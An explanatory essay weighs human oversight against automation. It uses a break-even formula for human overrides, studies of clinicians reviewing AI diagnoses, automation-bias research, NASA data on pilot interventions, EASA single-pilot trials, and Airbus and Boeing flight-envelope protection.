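# Trade-offs between human agency and predictability in automated systems

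## The question and how to count gains and losses

Automated systems do work that people used to do or could do, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, or marking a suspicious patch of tissue on a doctor's screen. Whoever designs such a system also decides how much human control remains, meaning a person's power to start, change, stop or veto what the system does. Human agency is broader. It is a person's capacity to make real choices and answer for them, which requires skill, understanding and authority as well as control. A pilot with working controls who has forgotten how to fly by hand has little agency despite having plenty of control.

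The first argument for removing people is that they cause accidents. They tire, lose attention and treat identical cases differently, and investigators have blamed pilots for many airline crashes. A machine applies the same rule throughout a night shift, and engineers who find a flaw in it can correct every copy. A more fundamental reason, given by Bainbridge (1983) in *Ironies of Automation*, is that a computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person, weighing more dimensions and applying more exact criteria. If the machine is better at the decision, letting a person overrule it mainly adds errors.

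Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, is nevertheless best known for the case for keeping people involved. Designers also make errors, which get built into the system. No set of operating procedures covers every situation, so operators fill the gaps, often without anyone recording it. She quoted an observation from 1975 that even highly automated systems such as power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. People also learn a process by running it, so some years after they stop doing the work, nobody is left who could repair what the designers missed.

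Each argument is right about some systems. Finding out which one applies to a given system requires counting the errors people correct and the errors they introduce.

### Predictability, safety and the roles a person can have

Predictability is how closely one can forecast a system's behaviour. It is easy to confuse with safety because designers often pursue both by taking choices away from people. But a system can be predictable and unsafe, like a pump that floods the basement every time the pressure passes a certain mark. A good emergency nurse is rather hard to forecast, since she does different things for patients who look alike on paper, and her patients may be safer for it. Removing the person usually narrows the range of possible outcomes, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining outcomes are good.

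A person's role can take several forms. She may operate the system herself while the machine advises or restrains her. The restraint may be a hard limit, which she cannot exceed, or a soft limit, which warns or resists her but which she can override. She may instead approve each action before the machine carries it out, or monitor the machine as it acts on its own, with the power to stop it. In a fully automated system, she has no role. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes a finer scale by Kaber and Endsley, with ten levels from manual control to full automation.

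The roles matter for counting gains and losses because they affect what a person can notice and how long she has to act. Someone who approves every action sees each one, at least in principle, while someone who monitors sees what the display shows her and may have only seconds to act. The power to stop a machine is useful only if the machine accepts the stop command, and theorists have modelled when a machine that is uncertain about human wishes should accept it.

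### The break-even rule

An override is any human action that replaces or blocks what the machine would have done. The machine's error rate is f. The catch rate c is the share of the machine's errors that the person notices and corrects, and the false override rate g is the share of its correct actions that the person wrongly overrides. An uncorrected error does harm L1, and a false override does harm L2.

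Without the person, the expected harm per decision is f·L1. With her, the errors she misses remain and her wrong overrides come on top, which makes f·(1 − c)·L1 + (1 − f)·g·L2. Subtract the second expression from the first, and keeping the person pays when

f·c·L1 > (1 − f)·g·L2.

With f = 1%, c = 50% and g = 1%, the machine gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong and 9,900 right. The person catches 50 of the errors but spoils 99 of the correct actions, so the pair makes 149 mistakes instead of the machine's 100. If all mistakes do equal harm, she increases the total harm. But if an uncorrected machine error does five times the harm of a wrong override, she reduces it. Measured in units of L2, the machine alone does 500 units of harm and the pair does 250 + 99 = 349. The machine alone and the pair do equal harm when L1 is 1.98 times L2.

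A reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly interferes with 1% of correct actions is competent, but 99 of every 100 actions she reviews are already correct. Over 10,000 actions, she would catch 50 errors and spoil 99 correct actions. With equal harms, even a reviewer who caught all 100 errors would come out only one decision ahead. The balance worsens as machines improve. At an error rate of 0.1%, with the same c and g, she catches 5 errors and spoils about 100 correct actions, so L1 must be about 20 times L2 for her review to break even.

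Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, had already offered an expected-value criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. Their method uses the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the person and for the machine, the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability that a failure occurs. The break-even rule applies the same kind of calculation to adding a person to a machine. It leaves out the person's salary and the delay they cause, and it treats L1 and L2 as averages, which can mislead when a few errors cause nearly all the damage.

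Very few workplaces measure c and g, but some medical experiments make it possible. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven studies in which clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw an AI system's output, and then made a final decision. They published how often each combination of right and wrong occurred, and c and g can be calculated from those counts.

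| Task | AI errors put right (c) | Correct AI outputs spoiled (g) | Accuracy, AI alone | Accuracy, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 203 of 306 (66%) | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 72 of 252 (29%) | 102 of 588 (17%) | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 55 of 64 (86%) | 25 of 224 (11%) | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 414 of 852 (49%) | 702 of 4,297 (16%) | 83% | 78% |
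| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 339 of 860 (39%) | 360 of 3,620 (10%) | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 546 of 869 (63%) | 360 of 3,467 (10%) | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) | 73% | 80% |

In four of the seven, the clinicians made the result worse than the AI's alone. The top and bottom rows show that a high catch rate is not, on its own, evidence that a reviewer helps. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors, far more than the endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions, but they still made the result worse because they also rejected a fifth of the AI's correct answers.

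Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the point. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always matches theirs when the two agree. Then the combination beats both of them if, and only if, the AI is wrong more often than right in the cases where the human prevails over it. When harms are equal, this is the break-even rule. They describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI reduces the human's willingness to correct it. The counts only partly support that reading, since the knee radiologists were quite willing to overrule the AI but did so in the wrong cases. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI with error rates between 17% and 30%, which left reviewers many errors to catch. With an error rate of 1%, the same clinicians would have done far more net damage.

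One solution is to have people review only some of the decisions. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a policy with two thresholds. The machine accepts the cases it scores above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends only the ambiguous middle to people. In the running example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions fall in the middle and 80 of the 100 errors are among them. A person with the same c and g who reviews only those 1,000 catches 40 errors and spoils about 9 correct actions, so total mistakes fall from 100 to 69 even though she is no better at the job. Muric and Minton also find regions where more review brings almost no benefit. The policy depends on the machine's errors falling mostly in the ambiguous middle, and nobody reviews the 20 errors it made with confidence.

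### Why the catch rate is not fixed

So far we have treated c as a fixed, known number. In practice, it depends on the machine, the person's recent work and the time since something last went wrong.

Part of the reason is that catching a failure takes several steps. A review of failure detection by MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises 1976 work by Curry and Gai, who split the response to a system failure into detecting it, identifying it and taking corrective action. Somebody who succeeds at each step four times out of five catches only about half of the failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Automation can weaken any of the three steps. The best-known mechanism is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which mostly impairs detection. Skill loss, the decline of a person's unaided performance after a machine has taken over or assisted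 the task, does more harm to identification and corrective action.

Bainbridge had put these effects into a single argument in 1983. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore wants to remove him from the system. She points out that the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she admits that figures are scarce because the people who have them are reluctant to publish numbers that are so hard to interpret. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection that nobody chose with a human being in mind, and the operator may get little support in doing them.

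The tasks left to the operator are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to its new level, but after a long spell of monitoring he may make it swing around the target, as an inexperienced operator would. If the readings then look odd, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action. Something has usually gone wrong already when he takes over, so the situation calls for more skill than average.

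Knowledge fades as well. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly when an alarm sounds has no time for this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Researchers have since looked for this kind of loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

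Monitoring is hard to sustain. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore install alarms, but somebody must then notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more serious problem is that the operator must check a computer that the plant uses because it does the job better than he does. He cannot repeat its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and the designers may have chosen the computer because they did not trust his judgement on that.

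Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She also thinks some responses should be automatic. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. A failure that unfolds within seconds requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

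*Ironies of Automation* is an argument built on scattered studies and contains no estimate of how far c falls. Linda Onnasch and colleagues made the standard attempt to measure this in 2014, with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared lower and higher degrees of automation. Since few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each one and averaged the rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The human-factors literature calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In the experiments that compared a machine that analyses information with one that also selects the action, the two performance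 correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, although those figures come from at most six experiments. Kaber and Endsley had recommended a medium level of automation, a popular compromise, but Onnasch's team found no level below which automation brought its benefits without these losses.

Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students, and critics objected to this. Jamieson and Skraaning put expert operators into a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), reported no sign of the trade-off. They argue elsewhere that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and that researchers should not expect to deduce performance in them from data of this sort. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020)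 that a plant valve had failed in the simulator, while the automation that helped operators through their procedures kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings leaned towards the lumberjack effect. The reply seems right about the valve, because working automation ought to make a plant fault easier to handle, and we learn little from that about what happens when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis included few real operators, and they call its application to real workplaces an open issue. Newer laboratory work agrees with the old. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues found that people with less automation in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation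 had missed. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size among professionals is unknown.

In the break-even rule, the catch rate c may fall along with the error rate f. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes this as the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Suppose the machine in the running example improves from a 1% error rate to 0.1% and the catch rate drops from 50% to 20%. The person now catches 2 errors in 10,000 decisions and spoils about 100 correct actions, so L1 must be about 50 times L2 for her to break even. This is partly offset because someone who has come to trust the machine probably overrides it less often in general, so g falls too. In the limit she never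 intervenes, c and g are both zero, and she neither prevents nor causes losses but is still paid.

Organisations that rely on human review tend to assume a value for c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI agent systems (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on such agents, shows how much the assumed value matters. When it lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% and kept the agents the same, the average share of cases that people had to review rose by 23 percentage points, and no policy that let the agent act at all exceeded 77.5% reliability.

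*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes measuring reviewers' performance instead, by planting known faults in the stream of work and recording how many they find, and by having them write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. It also suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's known error rate, because a reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if its failure rate is artificially raised, which in the terms of the rule increases both c and g. Sources also disagree about explanations. NASA slides on automation recommend transparency to soften the harm when automation fails, whereas Campagner and colleagues cite a growing literature in which machine explanations make people more deferential, because explanations persuade.

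### When every copy fails at once

The break-even rule uses averages, but two systems with the same average can behave very differently. In a common-cause failure, for example, one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. Automation makes such failures more likely because every copy of the software is the same.

If a thousand human operators each fail with probability 0.1% on a given day, independently, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day. The variance is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 1, so the standard deviation is also about 1. Most days would have zero, one or two failures. Ten or more would occur on about one day in nine million.

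If a thousand copies of one program replace them, all with the same fault, and some condition triggers that fault with probability 0.1% a day, the expected number of failures is still one a day. But on 999 days out of 1,000 no copy fails, and on the remaining day all thousand do. The variance is 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999, so the standard deviation is about 32. An evaluator who looks only at the failure rate per unit will call the two arrangements equally reliable.

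Whether the software or the human operators are more predictable depends on what is being predicted. It is easier to predict whether a day will pass without failures when the software is in charge, because it works perfectly on 99.9% of days, compared with only about 37% for the operators. But the number of failures is much easier to plan for with human operators. A hospital or a repair service can staff itself for one failure a day, and for three on a bad day, but it cannot keep enough people on hand for a thousand failures that come at once every three years or so. The software's early record is also likely to mislead, because a fleet with this fault has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a single failure. Managers tend to cut the number of people watching after such a year.

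Real systems fall between the two extremes, and even slight dependence between failures greatly increases the variance. If the failures of any two units have a correlation of 0.01, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, about 11, and the standard deviation goes from 1 to 3.3. Human operators are not fully independent either, because they attend the same courses, follow the same manual and read the same misleading display.

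A person can therefore help by making different errors from the machine's. Campagner and colleagues make a related recommendation, which they call functional de-correlation, that the human and the AI in a pair should err on different cases. Automation bias removes this difference. If a thousand reviewers each accept whatever their copy of the program shows them, they will all approve the same error when the program makes one.

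## How often airline pilots prevent accidents and how often they cause them

The airline industry collects large amounts of data on failures and very little on what crews do when a flight ends well, according to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019). This makes it hard to compare the errors people introduce with the errors they correct, even though investigators examine airline accidents in great detail.

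The best-known statistic from those records is that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. Holbrook and colleagues write that people have used it to justify plans to greatly reduce the role of human operators in aviation or remove them. The same paper discusses Uber's 2016 plan for city air taxis, in which the company named pilot error as a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that operators who wanted the safest possible service would move to full autonomy as quickly as they could.

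The 80% figure is a shaky basis for this, partly because it is an upper figure. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) cites two sources for it, a 2003 book on accident analysis and a 2000 magazine article about the navy's flying accidents. Naval flying is not much like airline flying.

The bigger problem is that the share of accidents involving human error leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented. Suppose that in some period human error would contribute to 8 accidents and mechanical failure alone would cause 12, so that human error is a factor in 40% of the total. If crews become better at handling mechanical failures and save 10 of those 12 flights, the number of accidents falls by half, to 10, but the share involving human error doubles to 80%.

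### NASA's count of interventions

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald advised against adding armour where returning aircraft had bullet holes, because the aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Holbrook and colleagues see a similar gap in aviation safety, although there analysts study the crashes and leave out the flights that landed. Only about one in five million passenger jet flights ends in a fatal accident, so nearly everything pilots do goes unexamined. Pilots and controllers rarely report how they cope with routine disturbances, because they regard it as part of the job.

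To estimate how often pilots prevent accidents, the NASA researchers used line observations, in which observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. They cited the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry, which found that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights.

The calculation appears in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), which a NASA team wrote for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 safe flights for every accident. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of those flights, they intervened 629,000 × 0.20 = 125,800 times per accident. Human error contributed to at most 80% of accidents, and 125,800 ÷ 0.8 gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident to which human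 error contributed.

Holbrook and Null put the same percentages into a two-by-two table. Per ten accidents, the cells work out as follows:

| | Flight ended safely | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human action identified | 1,258,000 | 8 |
| No human action identified | 5,032,000 | 2 |

The 157,000 is the ratio between the two cells in the top row. One would normally compare the rows of such a table, but here that would absurdly suggest that human action is very dangerous, because accidents are 16 times as frequent in the top row (8 in 1.26 million) as in the bottom row (2 in 5.03 million). This happens because "human action" means managing a malfunction in the left column and making an error in the right one. The table has no cell for errors pilots make on flights that land safely, or for malfunctions they manage on flights that crash.

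The table supports NASA's main point, that investigators look at a tiny, unrepresentative part of what pilots do, but it doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevent. The ALPA article obscures this by saying that pilots made the 157,000 interventions "to keep flights safe", which presupposes that the flights were in danger.

### How many interventions have to matter

A pilot who manages a malfunction has not necessarily prevented an accident. Some malfunctions would probably have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, and in other cases a machine could have done what the pilot did. Holbrook and colleagues describe the malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention", but a malfunction may require the crew only because the designers left that job to them. An aircraft without pilots would need software to handle the common failures.

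Let q be the share of interventions that averted an accident the automation alone would not have averted. For every accident that occurs, pilots avert 125,800 × q accidents and contribute to 0.8. If all accidents do equal harm, then by the break-even rule pilots are a net gain when 125,800 × q is greater than 0.8, or when q is greater than about 1 in 157,000.

In a million flights, pilots intervene about 200,000 times and 1.3 accidents involve human error. If one intervention in 10,000 averted an accident, pilots would prevent 20 accidents, far more than the 1.3 they contribute to. If only one in a million did, they would prevent 0.2, fewer than they contribute to. Nobody has measured what fraction of interventions avert an accident, so the data are compatible with both rates.

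Still, the threshold is very low, and two simplifications make it look higher than it is. The calculation treats every accident involving human error as one that removing pilots would prevent, but mechanics or controllers may have made some of those errors, and software developers would introduce new ones. It also counts only malfunctions, not the storms, traffic conflicts and runway problems that crews handle. Pilots very likely exceed the threshold with today's automation, which engineers designed assuming a crew would take over when it failed. It is much less certain that they would exceed it in an aircraft designed from the start to fly without a crew.

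Accident statistics will not soon show whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause. Holbrook and colleagues cite estimates that a safety measure can take up to six years to have a visible effect in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations. By then thousands of other things have changed. A better test would take the malfunctions recorded on ordinary flights, replay them in a simulator with a specified automatic system and no pilot, and count the accidents. Random sampling would be impractical, since showing with 95% confidence that q is below 1 in 157,000 would take about 470,000 replays without an accident. Researchers would have to grade the malfunctions by severity and concentrate on the serious ones. They would also need to count the errors that pilots make and correct on safe flights.

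NASA has begun to study how pilots prevent problems in flight. In recorded flight data, Holbrook and colleagues found that crews avoided excessive speed at 1,000 feet by resetting their speed or slowing their descent early. They say interviews are needed to learn why a pilot acted. Neither flight data nor interviews show what an automatic system would have done in the same situation.

### Flying with one pilot while the other sleeps

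Manufacturers' proposals for airliners are more modest than Uber's plan. Crews have been shrinking for decades. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a 1950s cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine whether commercial flights could manage with one pilot. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have a single pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. Supporters argue that little happens while a plane is cruising, that airlines would save on pay and training, and that pilots are scarce.

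EASA commissioned research on two versions of the proposal. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole flight. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. The 80% figure does little to support the proposal, because a large part of the second pilot's job is to catch the first pilot's errors. If pilots err often, removing the person who checks them is a bad idea unless a machine can check them equally well.

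In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews through two scenarios each in an Airbus A350 simulator. The pilot in command left the cockpit to "rest" and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill while the nearby Lisbon airport was closed because of crosswinds. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated and a second failed as the resting pilot returned. The returning pilot had to wait 15 minutes before taking part, to allow for grogginess after waking (sleep inertia).

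In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted without waiting, and in 4 of those 8 the crew changed the airport once the captain was back on duty. One lone pilot picked Lisbon without noticing it was closed and realised his mistake only while briefing the captain, who had also asked for a course to Lisbon. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot during the hydraulic failure and noticed because this set off a second warning. In 11 runs, the returning pilot did not fully follow the 15-minute rule. Many crews coped comfortably, though several pilots said an older aircraft would have made the hydraulic failure much harder to handle.

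These results show how a lone pilot can make mistakes, but not how much more often this happens than with two pilots together, because every run separated the crew. A captain who prefers another airport is also not necessarily correcting an error. The researchers say that nine crews are too few to estimate probabilities.

Nobody slept in the A350 tests. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which first officers slept in an A320 simulator while the captain flew. Recruitment was difficult, so only five of the planned ten crews were tested. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because an airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews completed the emergency actions about as fast as the two whose rest had ended on schedule, but with so few crews this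 is weak evidence that waking early makes no difference to speed. One of the three first officers woken early judged himself unfit to act and left the captain to finish alone. The captains' fatigue and boredom rose while they were alone, though starting the test day at three in the morning probably contributed.

### What the second pilot does

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined these experiments with surveys, interviews and earlier studies, and examined about two dozen situations that a lone pilot might face. Many of the problems they found concern things a second pilot does even though no one designed a system for them.

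Pilots can notice when a colleague is unwell. In a simulation from 1971, they took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation in the person next to them. A pilot can see a colleague sweating, closing their eyes or making odd inputs, and can ask what is wrong. The researchers found no single instrument that measures all the forms incapacitation can take. Software that looks for illogical inputs will be slow to detect a problem in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

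The second pilot's checks on decisions are equally hard to replace. A machine can check some predictable tasks, but the lone pilot has to check his own work on the rest, and the researchers found no technical or procedural solution to this. The sleeping pilot is a limited backup because sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, he has perhaps 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. The lone pilot may also need to use the toilet, since healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average and the planned solo period lasts up to two and a half.

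A lone pilot can end the solo period at any time by waking the other pilot, but may be reluctant to do so. In the A350 study, almost all pilots mentioned the pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason, and first officers thought this pressure would be worse if the colleague was the captain. Some pilots also feared that airlines would one day schedule flights that were legal only if each pilot's rest went as planned, so that waking the captain would mean landing before reaching the destination.

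Rutten, Zon and Roelen conclude that solo cruise flight cannot currently be shown to be as safe as cruise flight with two pilots. They did not find that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would compensate for the missing pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems work. European rules already let one pilot in a two-pilot cockpit nap for up to 45 minutes. But the burden of proof rests on whoever wants to change a very safe system, and the benefit looks small. The researchers expect no economic gain unless regulators extend the hours a crew may fly, and they found no sign of plans to do so.

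### Where the parties stand in 2026

EASA presents the outcome as expected, while Dubois calls it a change of heart in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo* column. The agency's rulemaking now concentrates on advanced cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. In the longer term it can imagine a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, but the technology must first prove beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. This order is sensible because using the technology alongside two pilots can produce a record of what it would have missed without them.

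*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA was moving towards requirements for AI in specific domains of aviation. The same month, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had allowed a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The exemption covered about 1,250 jets, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

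afm.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research, and linked EASA's pause to union opposition as well as safety concerns. A pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* describes the pilots' concerns as "substantiated" but adds that the study is not a final verdict. ALPA and other pilots' associations campaign under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two" for at least two pilots on the flight deck at all times. ALPA members' jobs depend on the outcome, and manufacturers' sales may too, which is a good reason to want the simulator replays done by someone independent of both.

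## Flight controls that pilots can and cannot override

Designers have to decide how far to let pilots push an aircraft. Airbus and Boeing chose differently when they put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, and airlines now fly both designs.

In older airliners, the pilot's controls move cables and hydraulic valves that move the surfaces on the wings and tail. These systems do not stop a pilot from flying too slowly or turning too steeply. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. Airbus made this standard starting with the A320 in 1988. Engineers can program the computers to provide flight envelope protection, which weakens or blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact.

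The four most important quantities are angle of attack, load factor, bank and speed. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Increasing it adds lift up to a critical point, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. The load factor n is lift divided by weight, measured in g, and equals 1 in level flight. Bank is how far the aircraft leans to one side. A slow aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay up, and a very fast one can suffer structural damage.

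In a level turn at bank angle φ, the vertical part of the lift must equal the aircraft's weight, so the load factor n is 1/cos φ. That gives 2 g at 60 degrees and about 2.6 g at 67 degrees. Stalling speed increases with the square root of n, so at 2.5 g the aircraft stalls at 1.58 times its usual stalling speed. A pilot who banks steeply to avoid something therefore brings the aircraft closer to both a stall and its structural limit.

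Airbus uses hard limits. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, which describes the A330, a pilot holding the stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft at most 67 degrees, and it rolls back to 33 degrees when the pilot lets go. The nose cannot go more than 30 degrees above the horizon or 15 degrees below it. Pulling the stick fully back produces the largest angle of attack the software permits, and the engines may go to full thrust automatically. If the aircraft flies too fast, the computers command the nose up and reduce the pilot's ability to push it down. The load limit is 2.5 g.

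Boeing built soft limits into the 777. As the pilot nears a limit, the controls become heavier and warnings appear, but he can exceed the limit by using more force. A 777 pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull 5 g if he thinks he needs to.

### What remains after a failure

Both designs depend on working computers and sensors, and both give the pilot more direct control as these fail.

| Condition | Airbus A330 | Boeing 777 |
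|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Normal law, with all hard limits | Normal mode, with soft limits |
| Some computers or sensors fail | Alternate law: the load limit stays and the pitch limit goes; bank, speed and angle-of-attack limits may go too | Secondary mode: no autopilot, and envelope protection lost or reduced |
| More of them fail | Direct law: no limits, and the surfaces follow the stick | Direct mode: the pilot's commands go straight to the surfaces |
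| All electrical power fails | Mechanical trim and rudder, enough to hold the aircraft level while the computers restart | Cables to the stabiliser and some spoilers, for the same purpose |

Airbus states that its protections survive any single system failure and that only certain multiple failures remove them. But SKYbrary lists some single faults, such as a failed elevator, that put the A330 into the milder form of alternate law, so at least the pitch limit seems less robust than Airbus states.

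The 777 also has a guarded switch that lets the pilot select direct control at any time. Airbus provides no single switch for this. Its pilots normally lose the limits only when something has broken, so they have to fly without them while also dealing with a fault. Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over only when things go wrong applies here in a milder form, because the pilot has been flying all along, but with the limits in place.

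### The argument about the last few g

In 1999, Aviation Today reported on the dispute between the two camps. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who ran aircraft evaluation for the pilots' union ALPA, wanted pilots to be able to exceed 2.5 g. Manufacturers build in a safety margin of 50%, so the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. Rogers pointed out that exceeding even 3.8 g does less damage to an aircraft than hitting the ground. He proposed a button on the stick that would allow another half g with each press.

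His side's best example was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot held the wings level against the uneven thrust until it could correct no further and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in two minutes. The crew pulled more than 5 g to recover, which tore off large parts of the tail. They landed in San Francisco.

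Pulling out of a dive at a higher load factor, n, does save height. At the bottom of a dive at speed V, the radius of the flight path is V²/((n − 1)g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second, the radius is 2,700 metres with n = 2.5 and 1,000 metres with n = 5. Pulling out of a 20-degree dive would take roughly 160 metres of height with n = 2.5 and 60 metres with n = 5.

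But this helps only if the aircraft is flying fast. The highest load factor a wing can produce before stalling is the square of the ratio of its speed to its stalling speed. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, a typical margin on approach, that is 1.3² = 1.69 g. The wing would stall well before reaching the 2.5 g limit, so Rogers's button would only remove the stall protection. John Lauber, who headed Airbus' safety office in Washington, similarly objected that another half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a real one. He added that nobody had the data to write a procedure or train pilots for such a button.

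Lauber argued mainly that the limits let an average pilot get the most out of the aircraft. A pilot about to hit a hill can pull the stick fully back without thinking about a stall. The aircraft then goes to its best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies full thrust, and it loses less height than if the pilot had tried to find that angle. Lauber also said that an Airbus A340 would not have got into the China Airlines dive, because its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to keep speed. This is plausible, but it applies to only one accident. He conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, and Rogers pointed out that the Airbus software included a special mode for an aircraft already outside the envelope, for example after another aircraft's wake had thrown it there.

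### Airbus's 89% figure

Lauber asked people to look at the record, which is now much larger. Airbus has publicised the claim that loss-of-control accidents fell by 89% on the latest generation of aircraft. The newest edition of its data, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), covers 1958 to 2025 and makes clear that the 89% refers to hull losses, which are accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair. For fatal accidents the reduction is 91%. Airbus calls the latest aircraft, which have fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection, generation 4. Both figures compare them with generation 3, which introduced electronic displays and better navigation.

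Generation 3 aircraft began flying in 1980, when flying was more dangerous, so their lifetime accident rate partly reflects that era. Rates for the last ten years avoid this problem, and they show 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights for generation 3 and none for generation 4. Generation 4 made about 21 million flights in 2025. Ten years of traffic at that level would have brought 12 or 13 such accidents at generation 3's rate. Traffic was lighter in the earlier years, but even if the expected number were half that, zero accidents would be very unlikely by chance.

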